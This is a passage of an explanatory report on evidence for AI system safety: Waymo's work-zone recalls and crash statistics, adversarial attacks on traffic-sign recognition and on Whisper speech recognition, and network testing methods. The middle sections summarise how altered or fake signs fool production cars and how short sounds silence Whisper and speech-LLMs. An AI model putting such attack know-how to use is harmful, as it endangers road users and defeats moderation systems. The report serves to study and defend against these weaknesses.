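The June remedy addressed both kinds of failure. According to the amended filing, it improved recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff help more when a car entered one. Yet Wilkins quotes a description of the later fault, which he links to the November filing, as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This covers both kinds of failure, so the June changes had apparently not fully solved either.

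One likely reason is that closures vary so much. A crew may set cones close together or far apart, on a bend or at night, with or without a flashing truck. Training on the closures the cars missed in April and May would help most with similar closures. Advance information about planned closures doesn't help when a crew starts early or closes a different lane after a crash, because Waymo's list doesn't contain that closure. The June recall also covered only fifth-generation cars, whereas the November recall covered both generations.

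A remedy can also reduce failures without eliminating them. Suppose the fleet passes 100 closures a day and enters one of them. If an update cut the failure rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000, a car would still enter a closed lane every ten days on average. The fleet also passes more closures as it grows. The June update may have reduced the rate, since the entries that led to the November recall began more than three months after the return to freeways, but nobody can tell without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period.

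Waymo had little time to find out before it returned to freeways, nine days after the first updates. By the rule of three, its cars would have to handle about 3,000 varied closures without entering a closed lane to support a failure rate below one in 1,000. Simulation can provide that many closures, but only of the kinds its designers thought to include.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argued that this was the third time a quick fix at Waymo had led to further incidents and then a recall, after the cases involving floods and school buses. He thought the company should have halted service and investigated after the first entry, on April 11. Halting only freeway trips would have prevented the five entries on April 19, and the disruption would have been modest even if the first entry had proved to be a fluke.

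Events since June support Koopman. Three cars entered closed lanes three days after the November 6 update. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA has also opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update worked, because most of the violations it is examining came after Waymo had installed the update.

### How Waymo arrives at 82% fewer injury crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Fortune reported in November that the company had found its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rivers gives Waymo's figure for serious crashes as 95% fewer.

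Waymo's researchers described the method for such comparisons in earlier papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They count every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever caused it, and divide the total by the miles driven. For the human benchmark, they use police crash records and mileage estimates from the same counties, leaving out freeways.

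They also adjust the benchmark to match where Waymo drives. For example, suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown, for an overall rate of 3.2. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8, because people with that mix of driving would crash more often. The correction favours Waymo in this example, since a Waymo rate of 0.9 would be 81% below the benchmark instead of 72%.

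The adjustment for unreported crashes is more open to dispute. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while people often settle theirs without calling the police. NHTSA researchers have estimated that about 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, so Waymo's method multiplies the recorded human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate would be about 26% of the human rate (18%/0.68) instead of 18%. That is still a 74% reduction, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment.

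Chance is an even smaller problem. If the benchmark were four injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 1,080 such crashes in 270 million miles, and Waymo would have about 194. A count of 194 could vary by about 27 either way by chance, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. This range doesn't account for errors in the benchmark, such as wrong mileage estimates, which are probably larger.

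The comparison is with average human driving, which includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes. That is reasonable for estimating the effect of replacing an average trip with a robotaxi, but it would overstate the benefit for a passenger whose alternative was a sober, careful driver in a new car.

The best outside check used insurance claims, which don't depend on police records. In 2024, researchers at the insurer Swiss Re and at Waymo compared 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance, a reduction of 92%. The reduction was 90% when the comparison included only people driving recent car models. But two claims is a small number, and the study is only partly independent because Waymo employees helped write it. Outsiders can also count Waymo's crashes themselves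 from the reports it files with NHTSA, but they rely mainly on Waymo for the mileage.

The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets. Even if unknown errors meant that Waymo's true rate relative to the benchmark was twice the measured one, the reduction would still be 64%.

### What the record permits on deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the same mileage provides far less evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet needs 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven nearly that far by June 2026. With no deaths in 270 million miles, the 95% upper bound on its death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate.

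But people have died in crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and a second car then struck and killed the rider. Waymo's software does not seem to have caused either crash. But the death rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to count these deaths too, or else exclude blameless drivers from both rates.

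| Deaths in 270 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.76 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.33 | 578 million |

At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over this distance is 2.9. The two recorded deaths are consistent with that rate, but also with a rate far below it or more than twice as high.

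Even a very safe fleet could easily fail the zero-death test. If Waymo's death rate were 82% below the human rate, the expected number of deaths in 270 million miles would be 0.53, and the chance of at least one would be 41%. The lower rate of serious crashes is therefore better evidence about Waymo's death rate than the number of deaths is, assuming, plausibly, that preventing serious crashes prevents deaths in roughly the same proportion. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also an average for all American roads, and the right benchmark for the streets where Waymo operates could be higher or lower.

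### Software updates and new roads

Many versions of the software drove the 270 million miles, but all these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver. Strictly, the totals describe an average of those versions rather than the one driving today.

This is not much of a problem for injuries. In 10 million miles, a new version with Waymo's average rate in the example above would have about seven injury crashes, compared with 40 for human drivers, so a version that was no safer than people would soon stand out. But even if there were no deaths in those 10 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Waymo can therefore recheck its injury rate after each major update, but any claim about deaths has to rely on evidence from older versions.

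Borrowing from the old software's record is reasonable if Waymo can show that an update changes little or makes nothing worse, for example by running the new version through recordings of past drives. An update made after a failure needs special care because it changes how the car weighs one hazard against another. A car that is more reluctant to enter coned-off lanes might brake harder for a stray cone in an open one. It would also be inconsistent to dismiss the spring's entries into closed lanes because the software has changed while counting every crash-free mile the old software drove.

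New road types weaken the inference further. Most of Waymo's miles are on city streets, and tens of millions of these provide very little evidence of how a car will respond to a lane closure at 65 miles an hour. If 5% of the 270 million miles had been on freeways, that would be 13.5 million, and even without a death the upper bound on the death rate would be 22 per 100 million miles. People also have fewer deaths per mile on freeways than on other roads, so Waymo would have to meet a stricter benchmark there with much less evidence.

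### Safer on average, with a repeated failure

An average can absorb a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a freeway closure, and on those miles Waymo's injury rate is 20 times the human one, or 80 per million miles instead of 4. On all other miles it is 0.72. The overall rate is

0.9999 × 0.72 + 0.0001 × 80 = 0.728

This is still 82% below the human rate of 4. The real entries would not change the injury statistics, because nobody was hurt.

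Waymo's cars run identical software, so when one misreads a closure, the next to arrive is likely to make the same mistake. This probably explains why five cars entered construction zones on one day in April and seven on one day in May. The 24 entries are therefore not independent failures. They may come from only a handful of closures, which makes it hard to estimate how often the software fails at a closure it has not encountered before.

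The average reduction in crashes benefits passengers and everyone else on the streets, but a car in a closed lane mainly endangers the road workers there.

The DMV based its decision on this risk. Rivers reports that DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active zones where there were workers and equipment. The DMV added that this had continued despite corrective actions and restrictions.

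Waymo replied that the Highway 101 entries had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It described the November recalls as standard steps in refining its technology and said its data confirm that it is making roads safer.

Waymo's data support its claim about city streets but don't address the DMV's concern. The lack of injuries in 24 entries is weak reassurance, since by the rule of three it is compatible with an injury in as many as about one entry in eight, even if the entries were independent. The bar stops only Waymo's freeway driving and lets its street service continue, where the evidence of a benefit is strongest. It could do harm if people drive themselves on freeways instead and crash more often than Waymo would have, but Waymo's freeway record is too short to show that they would.

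The most useful evidence for lifting the restriction would be the number of closures Waymo's cars had encountered while running the new software, how many different kinds there were, and how many the cars had entered. Waymo could collect much of this evidence with trained drivers at the wheel before it sends driverless cars past road crews again.

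## Altered traffic signs tested on production cars

An attacker could pick the input that a network handles worst, whereas the road crews whose cones Waymo's cars drove between were not trying to deceive them. A low failure rate in ordinary driving is therefore weak evidence about deliberate attacks. Since 2017, researchers have been altering stop signs so that people see a bit of graffiti but a network classifies the sign as a different one. When one team tried the published methods on production cars, most of the methods failed, but a newer kind of fake sign worked nearly every time.

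### Why small changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one takes three numbers from an image and reports a stop sign whenever this score is above zero:

score = 2a − 3b + c

If a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, the score is 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the classifier reports a stop sign. Changing each input by only 0.05, in the direction that lowers the score, gives 0.45, 0.35 and 0.05. The score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.3 to −0.1, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

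An image has far more than three numbers. With 10,000 inputs and weights of 1 or −1, changing every input by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 100. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 1. A network can therefore be robust to random noise and still be very vulnerable to an attacker.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but they respond roughly linearly to small changes in their input. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested a small version of Whisper on recordings altered by at most 0.5% of their peak level. Random noise raised the word error rate from 5.3% to 5.5%, while changes chosen to cause errors raised it to 76.8%. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) likewise warns that Whisper's resistance to natural noise does not carry over to deliberate attacks.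 Ruling out every harmful change below a given size requires a formal proof.

Changes this slight would not work on a street sign, because a camera would not register them and its view of the sign varies with distance, angle and light. Attackers who alter physical signs therefore use visible marks and try to make them look harmless.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known experiment is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Similar stickers fooled a second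 classifier in 87.5% of frames.

The team tested two classifiers it had built itself, not any car's own software. It knew all their settings and cropped each image to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random cropping, the share of images given the intended wrong label fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other, although most of the remaining images were also mislabeled.

A car also needs a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed the wider threat, arguing that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors, but Eykholt and colleagues soon adapted their method to fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial car's system.

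### Thirty combinations on four cars

Single successes like that one could not show whether the problem was general, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attack methods on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports the results for these methods, RP2 (from Eykholt's team), SIB and FTE. The paper lists five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but does not identify which four were tested because of an agreement with the manufacturers.

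The researchers tested whether stickers could keep a car from showing the driver a stop sign or a 25 mph limit. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five functions to test. The team couldn't inspect the cars' networks, so they designed each attack on two publicly available models and hoped it would also work on the cars. Three attack methods, two models and five functions gave 30 combinations, and the team drove past each sign three times.

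Every car displayed every unaltered sign. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign on all three runs and the other 28 never hid it, a success rate of 6.7%. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and no attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when transferring the attacks between research models. FTE, which had the highest published transfer rate at 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

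The linear example would suggest poor transfer. Suppose a second classifier uses the weights 2, 1 and −1. The altered inputs that made the first classifier miss the stop sign leave the second classifier's score unchanged at 1.2. An attack exploits one network's particular weights, and a car maker's network may have quite different ones.

However, the test is small. Three failures in a row are compatible with an attack success rate of up to 63%, so the test doesn't prove that any single combination is safe. The team also drove at only 5 mph, the speed limit in the rooftop car park they used. At that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with about two seconds at 30 mph, so its camera has many more chances to recognise the sign. The attacks might succeed more often on a real road.

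### Signs that the car remembers

Those extra chances matter because many cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues placed a sign in view of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for at most three seconds, but these systems kept it until the car had passed the sign's location.

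To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during every stretch of the approach, because one clear detection is enough for the car to remember it. To make the car display a sign that isn't there, an attack has to work only once. If the chance of success in each of m stretches is x, and the stretches are independent, then

- chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ
- chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

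With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these come to 3% and 97%. Earlier papers averaged the success rate over video frames, which would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the hiding attacks on the research models for which their inventors had designed them, at ordinary road speeds.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Estimate allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
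| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has a version that creates false stop signs, and allowing for memory raises its estimated success to 87.6%. These estimates probably exaggerate the contrast between hiding signs and creating false ones somewhat, because a pattern that fools a network at 20 metres is more likely than average to fool it at 15. This clustering of successes makes hiding signs easier than the formula implies and creating false ones harder.

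Memory also can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the cars. The one car without sign memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that was fooled had sign memory. Differences between networks probably matter at least as much.

### Fake signs

False signs did better on production cars, as expected if memory favours them. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that resemble logos or street art, then drove two production cars past them ten times in each arrangement. One car displayed a 5 km/h limit and the other a children-crossing sign, and the overall success rate was 97%.

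These tests recorded only what appeared on the display. In a simulator, a related pattern made a car stop for a non-existent stop sign in all ten trials, but this is weaker evidence than a test on a real car. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some patches cause errors that lead to unsafe driving.

The patterns were also somewhat conspicuous. Of 121 people who viewed images of them, only 21% thought they were seeing a real sign, and only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

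No repeat of the four-car test seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest new paper, *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026), addresses the problem of visible alterations by using near-infrared light, which cameras can register but people can't see. It reports high success rates against 12 research models at up to 20 metres, but does not test production cars.

Defences for the cars involve a trade-off between blocking attacks and detecting genuine signs. Ma and colleagues tried filters that search the image for suspicious patches. One, NutNet, cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but it also cut the detection of genuine signs to 4%. Another, NAPGuard, preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through.

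### Sounds that silence Whisper

Whisper's usual fault is writing words when nobody speaks, but Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *Muting Whisper* that adding a 0.64-second sound to the start of a recording could make the model produce an empty transcript. Whisper treats the sound as the marker that ends a transcript. The attack worked on more than 97% of clips across eight versions of Whisper, each with its own sound. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

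As with the signs, a sound made for one model is unlikely to work on another. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) repeated the result on two small English versions of Whisper, muting more than 93% of clips. Neither version's sound muted any clips on the other.

Language models that accept speech directly, a newer design, have the same weakness. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports attack success rates above 95% against them. Some of the attack sounds suppressed the model's output only for speakers of one gender or language.

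Live speech is harder to attack because the attacker can't hear words before the speaker says them. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, used a language model to predict the next words. In their strongest test, adding noise with a hundredth of the speech's energy raised the word error rate of the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 from 2% to 35.6%. This was about three times the error rate under the best earlier live attack.

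One possible defence is to compress and rebuild the audio before transcription, which removes fine detail. Prescott and colleagues found that this reduced Whisper's word error rate from 38.5% to between 9% and 11% under a milder version of their attack. They then tested attacks that took the compression into account. A standard one suggested that the defence still worked, but a better-designed one caused many more errors. Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it therefore gives weak evidence that it works.

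Wong and Shen had some success with a filter that removes high frequencies, but only on Whisper's smallest version and mostly in single runs. Raina and colleagues suggest running several different recognisers, because attacks that fool one model often fail on another, but this multiplies the computation needed.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training changes the network itself. During training, software repeatedly looks for the small change to each example that most increases the loss, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, it chooses the settings θ that minimise the average of

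max L(x + δ, y; θ), over all changes δ no larger than ε

where x is the input, y the correct answer and L the loss. In the three-number classifier, the worst change of size 0.05 costs 0.05 times the sum of the weights' sizes, so training of this kind favours smaller weights. But the weights also carry the evidence that the classifier uses on ordinary inputs, which is why resistance tends to cost accuracy.

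In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) adapted four public speech recognisers, including Whisper large-v3-turbo, to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then attacked the adapted models with noise designed on the public originals. Their method trains mainly against attacks on the original model, since that is the one an outsider can inspect.

| Training | Word error rate, ordinary speech | Word error rate under attack |
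|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

TransferBreaker is clearly the better of the two defences, but it adds about one error in every 40 words for all users, even those who are never attacked. Under attack, the error rate remains above one word in four. It rises to between 37% and 49% in Polish and Portuguese if the attacker knows the method and trains a similar model to practise on.

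The 92.6% result also shows that attacks tend to transfer between a public model and one adapted from it, since the adapted model inherits most of its settings from the original. A company that builds its product on a public model therefore gains little protection from keeping its own version secret.

### Why not just use a bag?

A vandal can disable a stop sign without machine learning by putting a bag over it, which takes a minute, costs almost nothing and works on every car and human driver. This is a very strong objection to the practical importance of attacks that hide signs, since 28 of the 30 combinations tested on production cars never worked.

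The usual reply is that a hidden attack can spread and last. People notice a bag over a sign and report it, but Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti, which most road users ignore. The same design could be put up at many junctions, and every car running the same software would probably misread it. Ma and colleagues add that a false sign does not have to touch a real one, so inspecting the existing signs would not reveal it.

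The reply is more convincing for false signs than for hidden ones. Drivers would find a visible fake 5 km/h sign on a motorway absurd and report it. If only the car's software detects the sign, the driver behind would not know why the car is slowing down. Even so, the evidence that the attack would work at scale comes from two cars, and most people in the viewing test found the patterns out of place.

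Checking detected signs against a map could catch many false ones, such as a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. Wang and colleagues checked 13 car brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence in manuals or on official websites that the system uses anything but the camera.

The vandal comparison hardly applies to speech, because anyone can copy a sound file perfectly and attach it to thousands of recordings without going anywhere. Raina and colleagues worry that people could use such a file to get hate speech past moderation systems that rely on transcripts. A voice-activity detector should catch the simplest version of this attack by finding speech where the transcript is blank.

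None of these studies describes an attack of this kind by anyone other than researchers, and no public record seems to link one to a crash. This is some evidence that the attacks don't much attract criminals, but one could also go unnoticed, because a car that misses an altered stop sign leaves much the same record as a car that misses an ordinary one. Investigators would have to think of examining the sign.

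## Testing neural networks by coverage and by changed inputs

To search well for a network's failures before release, a developer has to know how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised, and has to recognise wrong outputs without paying someone to label every image or recording. Software engineers proposed neuron coverage to measure thoroughness and metamorphic testing to find errors without labels. Neuron coverage has done badly in experiments. Metamorphic testing finds real errors, but it can't show how often a system will fail in use.

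### Code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of its branches, that run at least once during testing. If anti-lock brake software has separate instructions for dry roads and for ice, and every test uses a dry road, the instructions for ice never run and the tests can't reveal a mistake in them. A coverage report would show that those instructions didn't run. Low coverage means that much of the program is untested, but full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct, because a line can work for one speed and fail for another.

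A neural network's code has few branches of this kind. It multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and passes the results to the next layer. A photograph of an empty road and one of a child in the road are processed by the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured this on 15 networks, including image classifiers, steering systems and malware detectors. For each network, ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, and line coverage doesn't measure how thoroughly the tests exercise them.

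### Counting neurons

DeepXplore counts neurons instead. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network's layers, and it combines the numbers it receives into a single output. Pei and colleagues treat a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

Take a network of four neurons and two test inputs, with a threshold of 0.5.

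| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Input B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Covered? | yes | yes | no | yes |

Coverage is 3/4, or 75%. With a threshold of 0.75, only neuron 1 would count and coverage would be 25%. With a threshold of 0, coverage would be 100%. The score therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which the tester chooses.

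Pei and colleagues argued that neuron coverage was a better measure than code coverage because each neuron tends to detect its own feature. Ten inputs that ran all the code covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. In one digit-reading network, two images of the same digit shared about 74 of roughly 84 active neurons, while images of different digits shared about 46.

They also built a tool that takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image until the networks disagree, while trying to activate neurons that no earlier test had activated. Disagreement means at least one network is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image. The tool found thousands of such cases. In one, a network correctly steered left on a bend, but steered right, towards the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

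But the disagreements alone don't show that coverage helped. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding the coverage goal made the altered images differ 7% to 30% more from the originals, but the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues argue that the number of disagreements is a poor measure because many can be trivial variants of one fault. That is fair, but larger pixel changes don't show that the faults are more varied.

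### DeepGauge's finer criteria

A neuron that has exceeded its threshold once may still behave differently at other values. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) therefore recorded each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data and defined several finer criteria. The table applies these criteria to the same four neurons, assuming that the neurons form one layer and that each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 0.8 in training.

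| Criterion | What the tests have to reach | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage, k = 2 | Each of k equal sections of every neuron's training range | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Boundary coverage | Values below and above every neuron's training range | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Strong activation coverage | Values above every neuron's training range | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Top-k coverage, k = 1 | Every neuron being among the k most active in its layer | 1 of 4 (25%) |

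In practice they used 1,000 or 10,000 sections per neuron. A further measure counts the different combinations of most active neurons across the layers.

To test whether the criteria respond to faults, Ma and colleagues added adversarial images to ordinary test sets. On one small digit-reading network, this raised 10,000-section coverage from 39.7% to as much as 52.3%, and boundary coverage from 9.1% to as much as 16.2%. They took this as a sign that tests with higher coverage could be more likely to find defects.

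The experiment lacked a proper control, which weakens its results. Adding images can never lower these scores, and the adversarial images doubled the size of each test set. A proper control would have added the same number of new ordinary images. In one case, adding 10,000 images designed to fool a network left its strong activation coverage unchanged at 14.9%, so a test set can gain many failures without any change in the score.

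### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) offered another explanation for the early successes. Fine-grained coverage criteria divide a network's possible activity into a huge number of small regions. Adversarial examples occur throughout these regions, while natural images occupy very few. A tool that alters images to reach new regions will therefore find many failures almost wherever it searches. On this view, the tools found faults because they were searching for adversarial inputs, and coverage contributed little. The experiments were only preliminary, but the argument showed that coverage had to be tested separately from the search.

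Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, came much closer to doing this. They took two standard attack methods and added a term that rewards more even activity across neurons, which tends to raise coverage. By varying the weight on this term, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks: four that read digits, two that classify photographs and two that steer a car. They checked whether suites with higher coverage caused errors more often.

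The attacks succeeded on an average of 65% of images with no weight on coverage and 35% at the highest weight. Across eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, there were 64 correlations between coverage and attack success, of which only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Both strongly positive correlations came from the same digit-reading network under the same attack. Under the other attack, that network's correlations at the same thresholds were slightly negative.

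Part of the fall from 65% to 35% may have occurred because a search with two goals usually does worse on each. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using coverage as a target when generating tests, but it is less conclusive about using coverage to grade an existing set of ordinary images.

Raising coverage also skewed the test images towards one label. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 images of each digit and altered them until coverage had risen by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the images as 8. Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so making images resemble an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

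Even if each neuron detected one clear feature, full coverage would guarantee little. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single photograph containing both would cover both neurons, but the network might still fail on a stop sign with no vehicle nearby. Four neurons that can each be on or off have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, and one input that activates all four gives 100% coverage while testing only one of them.

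Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the problem that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases, which no refinement of the coverage criteria would solve. If every bear in both sets stands in snow, the tests will activate whatever neurons respond to bears and snow, but they won't show how the network handles a bear on grass.

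### A better measure, and its problems

Defenders of coverage can reply that the early measures were crude. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues listed eight requirements for a good criterion, including that it use neurons' exact outputs instead of thresholds and account for how neurons vary together. They proposed a measure called NLC, based on the variances and covariances of the outputs in each layer, and reported that it did better than the older criteria.

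Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, examined this reply in detail. Their simplest objection needs only one neuron. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. After two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5, it is

(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²)/4 = 62.5

The developer has run more tests and the measured coverage has fallen. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the final score is 62.5, whereas the score stays at 100 if those two come last, because they are ignored. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same photographs 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. They also found that a network's last layer contributed more than 89% of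 the total, so the score largely leaves out the other layers.

NLC has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Its good results also came partly from an assumed ranking of test sets. For example, Yuan and colleagues assumed that ordinary test images should score higher than slightly altered images that the network still classified correctly. Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network and found that the ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images 46. That difference could easily be chance, but it does not support the assumed ranking.

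Kim and colleagues still accept that NLC could help a tool generate new tests, and they consider Yuan and colleagues' experiment on this well designed. They recommend comparing coverage criteria by checking how each one's score changes across test sets that find different numbers of real or planted faults. Nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of real faults for this purpose, so a high coverage score is still little reason to trust a network.

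### Testing without correct answers

Metamorphic testing checks whether an expected relation holds between two outputs. A tester runs the system on an input, changes the input in a known way and runs the system again. If the two outputs break the relation, at least one is probably wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the correct output for either input.

**Fog on a road image.** Suppose a network steers 4 degrees left on a clear image of a bend. The tester adds light fog with image software and requires the new angle to be within 3 degrees of the old one. A new angle of 5 degrees left passes, and 6 degrees right fails. This requirement applies to steering but not speed, because a car should slow down in fog. If the fog hides the bend completely, a different angle isn't evidence of a fault.

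A speech recogniser transcribes a recording as "take two tablets a day". When mild background noise is added, it writes "take ten tablets a day". One word in five has changed, so the word error rate between the two transcripts is 20%. A test that allows no changes would flag this, but it would pass a recogniser that wrote "ten" both times, even if the speaker said "two".

A tester translates "The nurse gave the patient the tablets" into German, replaces "nurse" with "doctor" and translates it again. Both translations should have a subject, a verb, a recipient and an object. If the second leaves out the patient, the structures differ and the test reports an error. If it says the patient gave the doctor the tablets, the structure is unchanged and the test misses a serious error. The test can also raise false alarms, because changing one noun sometimes changes the structure of a correct translation.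 "The patient took a tablet" and "The patient took a walk" differ by one noun, but good German uses a different construction for the walk.

DeepTest (Tian and colleagues, 2018) applied changes such as blur, rain and fog to road images and reported thousands of steering errors. DeepRoad, from the same year, used an image generator to add rain and snow and also exposed new faults. However, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that many of the images DeepXplore and DeepTest generated were completely white, yet the tools still treated the original steering angle as correct. No person or program could steer correctly from a blank image, so these errors are false alarms. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not report what share of the total they make up, so it is hard to know how many of the reported errors were genuine.

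For speech, Barański and colleagues added noise around correctly transcribed clips. This is close to a metamorphic test, since noise without speech should add no words to the transcript. Whisper often added words when the noise was long. The experiment counted only repeated text and known invented phrases, which should have kept false alarms low but would have missed any other invented sentence.

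The clearest false-alarm figures are for translation. In 2020, Pinjia He, Clara Meister and Zhendong Su replaced single words in 200 English sentences and compared the structures of the translations. They found 64 genuine problems in Google Translate and 70 in Microsoft's Bing translator, and about 30% of the alarms were false for each. A developer who can check a hundred alarms in an afternoon can tolerate that rate, but it would be far too high for warnings shown to a patient during a consultation. Both services have changed a great deal since then, so the counts are weak evidence about today's versions.

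### Why passing is not a failure rate

A system can pass every metamorphic test and still be wrong, because the tests measure only whether its outputs are consistent. For example, a network passes if it fails to detect a cyclist in both a clear image and a foggy version of it.

The results also depend on which changes the tester chooses and how strong they are. In the noise test, Whisper failed in 0.3% of cases with one-second noises and 44.5% with thirty-second ones. Neither figure is its failure rate in a clinic, which depends on how often each kind of noise occurs there. A system that passes may also still fail on untested inputs, and ruling those failures out would take a formal proof.

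Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, give a definition that does include expected use. The probability of failure is

Σ (1 if the network is wrong on input x, otherwise 0) × (probability of meeting x in use)

summed over all possible inputs. The set of probabilities is called the operational profile. Nobody can list every camera image, but a tester can group images by condition, estimate the error rate in each group and weight it by how common the condition is. The figures below are invented.

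| Condition | Share of use | Error rate in tests | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
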